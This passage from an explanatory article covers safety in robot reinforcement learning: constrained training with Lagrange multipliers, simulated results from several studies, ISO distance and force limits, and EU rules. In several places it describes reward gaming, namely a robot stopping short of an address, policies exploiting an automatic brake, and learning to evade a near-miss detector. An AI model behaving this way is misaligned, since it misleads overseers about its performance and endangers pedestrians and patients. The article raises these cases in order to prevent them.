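| Pushing rubbish into a tray | 9 successes, 0 violations | 0 successes, 6 violations | 3 successes, 26 violations |
| Sweeping rubbish into a bag | 7 successes, 0 violations | 0 successes, 9 violations | 0 successes, 33 violations |

SLAC had 5 violations in total, against 45 and 130 for the other two. The penalties may have worked well partly because they applied before the robot had a task to finish, when no deadline made a collision worthwhile. By the time it was earning points for a clean whiteboard, it had already learned to favour gentle movements. The task rewards also penalised collisions and large forces.

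Hu and colleagues do not define what counts as a violation, and none of their tasks rewarded speed. The method would also need changes before a robot could use it near pedestrians. The robot chooses a new movement only about every five seconds, and the program that carries out the movement receives no camera image in between. A delivery robot travelling at 4 kilometres per hour would cover about 5.6 metres in that time.

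### How a constraint sets its own price

A constraint spares the designer from having to guess the right penalty. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, give the usual formula:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, cₜ is the cost (the harm recorded at that step), and d is the budget. E is the average over many runs, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight.

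Most methods enforce the budget with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as an adjustable price. The robot trains on r − λc, as it would with an ordinary penalty, but the training program changes λ after each batch of runs:

new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (average cost − d))

The step size η controls how fast the penalty for each harm changes. The penalty rises in the next batch if the robot causes more harm than the budget allows, and falls if the robot stays under budget.

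In the red-light example, the designer had to calculate a penalty of 400,000 points. With a constraint, the designer sets the tolerable number of collisions, and training searches for the penalty needed to stay within that limit. This also gives some protection against business pressure. If a manager doubles the points for speed and engineers retrain the robot, λ can rise to match, while a fixed penalty would not change.

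When harm is rare, the penalty λ changes erratically. Suppose the limit is one collision per 100,000 crossings, the robot has one per 10,000, and λ changes after each batch of 1,000 crossings. About 90% of batches will contain no collision, and λ will fall slightly after each of them even though the robot collides ten times as often as the limit allows. A batch with one collision raises λ by 99 times as much as a collision-free batch lowers it, so λ trends upward. But the robot will often train for thousands of crossings while the penalty is falling.

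### Results from simulated robots

Tayal and Nambi compared several safeguards on vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. For the simplest task, a toy car, they used a smaller controller. The constraint in the table is SafeVLA, an earlier method that uses a Lagrange multiplier. The filter, VisionCBF, corrects the policy's actions as it runs, without changing the policy itself. ShieldVLA is their own method.

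Each cell gives the share of 200 runs in which the robot reached its goal without a violation, followed by the average safety cost per run.

| Simulated task | No safeguard | Constraint | Filter | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a toy car | 8%, 45.7 | 22%, 2.66 | 18%, 1.31 | 32%, 1.30 |
| Driving through a cluttered room | 30%, 22.2 | 34%, 14.6 | 38%, 12.1 | 54%, 6.90 |
| Finding a place in a home | 45%, 13.2 | 59%, 1.82 | 24%, 1.22 | 68%, 1.44 |
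| Fetching an object in a home | 15%, 14.1 | 34%, 8.98 | 18%, 6.34 | 49%, 5.50 |
| Reaching past an obstacle | 10%, 45.0 | 34%, 13.4 | 29%, 6.8 | 45%, 3.50 |

The constraint lowered the cost and raised the success rate in every task. The filter lowered the cost further, but in home navigation it cut the success rate to about half the rate with no safeguard.

ShieldVLA trains a second network to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current position. If it can, the robot is trained only on the task. If it can't, the robot is trained only to get back to safety, so a robot already in the path of a bus would earn nothing for finishing its task quickly.

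Tayal and Nambi also used the same network to set a penalty everywhere, with a Lagrange multiplier adjusting its weight. In the cluttered room, success fell from 54% to 33% and the cost rose from 6.9 to 7.8. This is the study's most direct evidence that trading safety against reward everywhere is worse than separating the two.

Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA cut safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA. The five reductions in their table average about 47%, which is still a large improvement. But ShieldVLA failed in 32% to 68% of runs, depending on the task, and Tayal and Nambi have not yet tried it on a physical robot.

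### What an average budget allows

Two very different robots can count as equally safe under a limit on average harm. Suppose a bruised ankle counts as 1 point of harm and a broken hip as 1,000. If one robot bruises an ankle once every 100 trips and another breaks a hip once every 100,000, both average 0.01 points per trip, so both meet a limit of 0.01. A robot that is harmless on 99 streets but dangerous outside one school would also meet the limit if its average were low enough.

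In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured the worst runs as well as the average. They trained simulated cars with a Lagrange multiplier and a cost budget of 25 per run, and called any run with a cost above 100 a catastrophe. With the standard method, 14% of runs were catastrophes in light traffic on a small map, and 31.6% in heavy traffic on a large one. Because the budget applies to the average, individual runs can exceed it, but this explains only part of the result, since some of the trained policies also exceeded the budget on average.

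A designer can limit the chance of a bad run instead. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on AI systems that act in the physical world, gives a constraint of this form for planning:

probability that the robot keeps every safety limit ≥ 1 − ε

With ε at 0.001, at most one plan in a thousand may break any limit, assuming the robot's predictions are right. This controls how often plans break a limit, but not how badly. The simple version of the measure in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem, because it scores every unsafe scenario as 1 and every safe one as 0. A delivery company would do better to set separate maximum probabilities for bruises and for fractures.

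None of these versions helps if the robot's sensors miss the harm. In the hypothetical gallbladder operation, the hurried method injures the bile duct three times as often as the careful one, but the system detects only a third of the injuries. If the hospital set the budget at the careful method's true injury rate, the hurried robot's detected rate would equal the budget, and λ would not rise.

When passengers fall on a braking bus, the robot likewise records a cost of zero, so the penalty for harm goes down, if anything. Tetteh and Fleming note that common driving benchmarks register a cost only at the moment of collision. To provide an earlier warning, they had an image model compare each scene with phrases describing danger. On the racing track where they tested this, the model's scores did not rise before a collision.

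### Gaming the reward within the constraints

Singha (2026) argues in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* that a system can satisfy every safety constraint and still game its reward. A constraint limits only the quantities it specifies. If the reward misdescribes the goal, the system can exploit that error while staying within the limits.

For example, if a delivery counts as complete when the robot comes within 15 metres of the address, the robot could avoid crossing a busy road by stopping on the far side. It would obey every limit on speed, distance and force, but the customer would have to cross the road to collect the meal.

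Singha doesn't test this argument, but it needs little testing, since the formula for a constraint doesn't correct the reward. The more completely the constraints cover physical harm, the less of it gaming can cause. If they covered every injury, the remaining gaming would waste time or money without hurting people.

Singha proposes reducing a reward when several estimates of its value disagree, or when human raters disagree about it. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents in tests that used simulated raters instead of people. The method depends on the assumption that rewards are most likely to be wrong where they are uncertain. In the example above, every estimate would agree that the robot had come within 15 metres, so the method would probably not reduce the reward.

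### Keeping a minimum distance

*Physical AI* describes hard limits as a division of labour in which the policy proposes an action and a separate safety layer allows or blocks it. Such a filter need not make a robot less useful. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added one to existing robot policies and reported over 50% better obstacle avoidance and nearly 10% higher task success. The home-navigation filter, by contrast, performed poorly. A filter can raise task success by preventing collisions that would ruin the task, but it can lower success by blocking the only way through.

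Factories have used hard limits for much longer. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the workplace around it. The new edition includes the rules for people and robots sharing a space, which ISO had published separately in 2016 as ISO/TS 15066.

One of those rules is speed-and-separation monitoring. The robot must slow down or stop if a person comes closer than a minimum distance, S:

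S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z

- v_h is the person's speed towards the robot. If the system doesn't measure it, the 2016 rules use 1.6 metres per second.
- v_r is the robot's speed towards the person.
- T_r is the time the robot takes to react, and T_s is the time it then takes to stop.
- B is the distance it covers while braking.
- C allows for a hand or arm reaching past the sensor before the sensor detects it.
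- Z allows for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

The formula assumes that the person keeps walking towards the robot until it has stopped. Take a delivery robot that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and let C and Z add up to 0.2 metres:

| Robot's speed | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| 1 km/h | 1.0 metre |
| 4 km/h | 2.2 metres |
| 8 km/h | 4.4 metres |

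These distances do not depend on the robot's score, so time pressure cannot change them. But on a pavement 2 metres wide, a robot that obeyed them would have to stop for almost everyone it met. To keep it moving, its designers would need to assume that most pedestrians will not walk straight into it, and the robot would then depend on its predictions of where people are going.

A learned policy can also adapt to the limit. A policy trained with an automatic brake may learn to approach people at full speed, because the brake prevents the collisions that would lose it points. Engineers can discourage this by counting every automatic stop as a failure, as in the ENPIRE experiments with two-armed robots. They also need to test what happens when the brake's sensor fails to detect someone.

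### Limiting the force of contact

The other main rule for shared spaces allows contact but limits its force. ISO/TS 15066 lists limits for different parts of the body, based on when healthy adults begin to feel pain. For a brief impact, the limit is 280 newtons on the chest and 260 on the shin. In the crash tests described earlier, a 60-kilogram robot moving at its highest speed hit a child dummy's chest with 1,260 newtons.

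Engineers can convert a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body part as a spring:

maximum speed = F / √(μ × k)

F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part and μ is the effective mass of the robot and the person together. ISO/TS 15066 gives the lower leg a stiffness of 60,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 75 kilograms. For a 40-kilogram delivery robot, μ is about 26 kilograms, so

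maximum speed = 260 / √(26 × 60,000) ≈ 0.2 metres per second

or less than 1 kilometre per hour. At 4 kilometres per hour, the robot would exceed the limit several times over. That would probably hurt but would not necessarily injure anyone, because the limits mark the start of pain. A soft bumper would reduce the force. The limits also come from adults, so they may be too high for a child or a frail older person.

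A general cap on force would make little sense for a surgical robot, because cutting tissue is part of its job. Designers can instead limit how hard it pulls or keep its instruments out of certain regions. Those limits work only if the robot can identify the tissue it is touching. A robot that mistakes the common bile duct for the cystic duct could cut the wrong one without exceeding any force limit.

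### Rules for delivery and surgical robots

ISO 10218 excludes both medical robots and service robots in places open to the public, so it covers neither of the two cases. Delivery robots are subject to both product law and traffic law. A 2020 Pennsylvania law, for example, lets them travel at up to 12 miles per hour in pedestrian areas and 25 on roads. The pedestrian limit is equal to 5.4 metres per second, compared with 3.1 metres per second in the fastest of the crash tests.

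In the European Union, a pavement robot generally counts as machinery. The EU adopted a new Machinery Regulation in 2023, which is due to replace the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Three of its requirements are especially relevant to robots that learn:

- An autonomous mobile machine must either work in an enclosed area or be able to detect people and obstacles nearby.
- The control system of a machine that learns must not make it act outside its defined task and movement space.
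- Software that performs a safety function must allow the recording of its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

The regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety components that rely on machine learning, such as a learned program that detects pedestrians and triggers the brake. A learned policy that decides when to cross the road might avoid this assessment if the manufacturer does not treat it as a safety component.

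The EU regulates surgical robots under its Medical Device Regulation, and the FDA regulates them in the United States. Manufacturers commonly follow ISO 14971, a standard for managing the risks of medical devices, and IEC 80601-2-77 adds requirements for robotic surgical equipment.

None of these rules covers what a designer should reward. Speed caps, minimum distances and force limits restrict what the robot can do, however its designers score it. Even the rule about staying within the defined task would not prevent a robot from crossing on red, since crossing roads is part of delivering meals. Risk management comes closest to governing the objective, because a manufacturer that lists "the robot earns points for finishing early" as a hazard would have to deal with it, but this depends on someone recognising the hazard.

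Penalties and constraints change the objective, but no general rule requires them. A company could therefore comply with the rules while using a reward function that gives more weight to saving a minute than to avoiding a broken ankle, as long as its other safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

### The cost of stopping too readily

A stationary robot can also put people in danger. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, described crossing a road and finding a Starship robot stopped on the ramp she needed to reach the pavement. She was stuck in the road with the lights about to change. The university paused the robots' trial. A speed cap or a collision penalty would not have helped her, because the robot wasn't moving and hadn't touched anyone.

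If an automatic brake stopped a robot needlessly on one crossing in 100, a fleet with Starship's 125,000 crossings a day would make 1,250 such stops in the road each day. A less sensitive brake would reduce that number but miss more real pedestrians. Whoever sets the sensitivity is therefore trading off speed against safety, even though the robot can't.

A robot can also record a low safety cost because it does very little. On Tetteh and Fleming's racing track, none of 1,000 test runs completed the first of seven stages, and the policies that recorded less harm had mostly travelled less far. In heavy traffic, their added image model cut catastrophes from 31.6% to 19.4%. But the share of runs with no safety cost and almost no reward rose from 5.2% to 28.6%, so part of the improvement may have come from cars that hardly drove.

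In surgery, every pause keeps the patient under anaesthetic for longer. If a robot stopped 20 times for 30 seconds each, it would add 10 minutes to the operation. Stopping can also be the wrong response, since a blood vessel that starts to bleed will keep bleeding if the robot freezes. Engineers have to decide in advance where a safe stop is for both surgical and delivery robots. For the delivery robot, it is usually the kerb and not the middle of the crossing.

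He and colleagues also argue that a mathematical proof that a robot is safe in every possible situation has to allow for extremely unlikely ones, which can make the robot too cautious to use. They recommend proving instead that the failure rate is below a fixed threshold, then lowering the threshold over time. One threshold they mention for robots that handle objects is one failure per 10,000 items. That rate may be fine for dropped parcels but would be far too high for injuries.

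Excessive caution also tempts people to weaken the safeguard. Uber delayed its test car's emergency braking because false alarms made the car brake violently. A delivery company whose robots kept blocking the pavement would face similar pressure. It could treat the time its robots spend obstructing people as a harm with its own budget, so that engineers can't meet the collision budget by leaving robots parked on ramps.

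### Auditing the reward and counting near misses

Auditing a reward function before training takes little work and can reveal a bad trade-off before anyone builds the robot. To calculate Knox and colleagues' indifference point, an engineer needs only the formula and a few estimates of trip length and speed. Engineers have to repeat the audit whenever somebody changes a weight, including for business reasons. If the designers use a constraint, they should check the budget and the definition of cost in the same way.

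An audit is weaker at finding harms that the formula leaves out. An auditor can look for them by listing the people who could get hurt, including bus passengers and cyclists, and checking whether an injury to each would change any term in the formula. If it wouldn't, the harm is a missing attribute. The auditor may still leave someone off the list, so a company also has to watch what happens after release.

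The comparison of careful and hurried crossings described earlier needed about 120,000 crossings of each type. If the company counted near misses instead of collisions, and near misses happened once in 100 careful crossings and twice as often in hurried ones, about 1,200 of each type would be enough. This comparison is useful only if near misses and collisions rise together, which the company would have to check.

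The near-miss count should stay out of the training reward. A robot rewarded for a low count may learn to avoid triggering the detector, for example by passing people just outside the distance that counts as a near miss. *Physical AI* recommends keeping the feedback used for scoring hidden and separate from the experience a robot may learn from. It also treats safety as a condition for accepting a system, which good performance elsewhere cannot offset. A company that followed this advice would reject a faster version with too many near misses. Repeatedly choosing versions by the same count could still favor those that evade the detector, so people should also review a sample of the recordings.

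A clean record needs to be long before it proves much. *Physical AI* gives the highest accident rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after N independent trials without an accident:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

To show that the accident rate is below one in a million, a company would need about 3 million crossings without an accident. Starship's fleet makes that many in 24 days, but the company would have to collect much of the evidence again after a major software update. A surgical robot would collect evidence far more slowly, so hospitals would need to review video of individual operations for skipped checks and follow up with patients for months.
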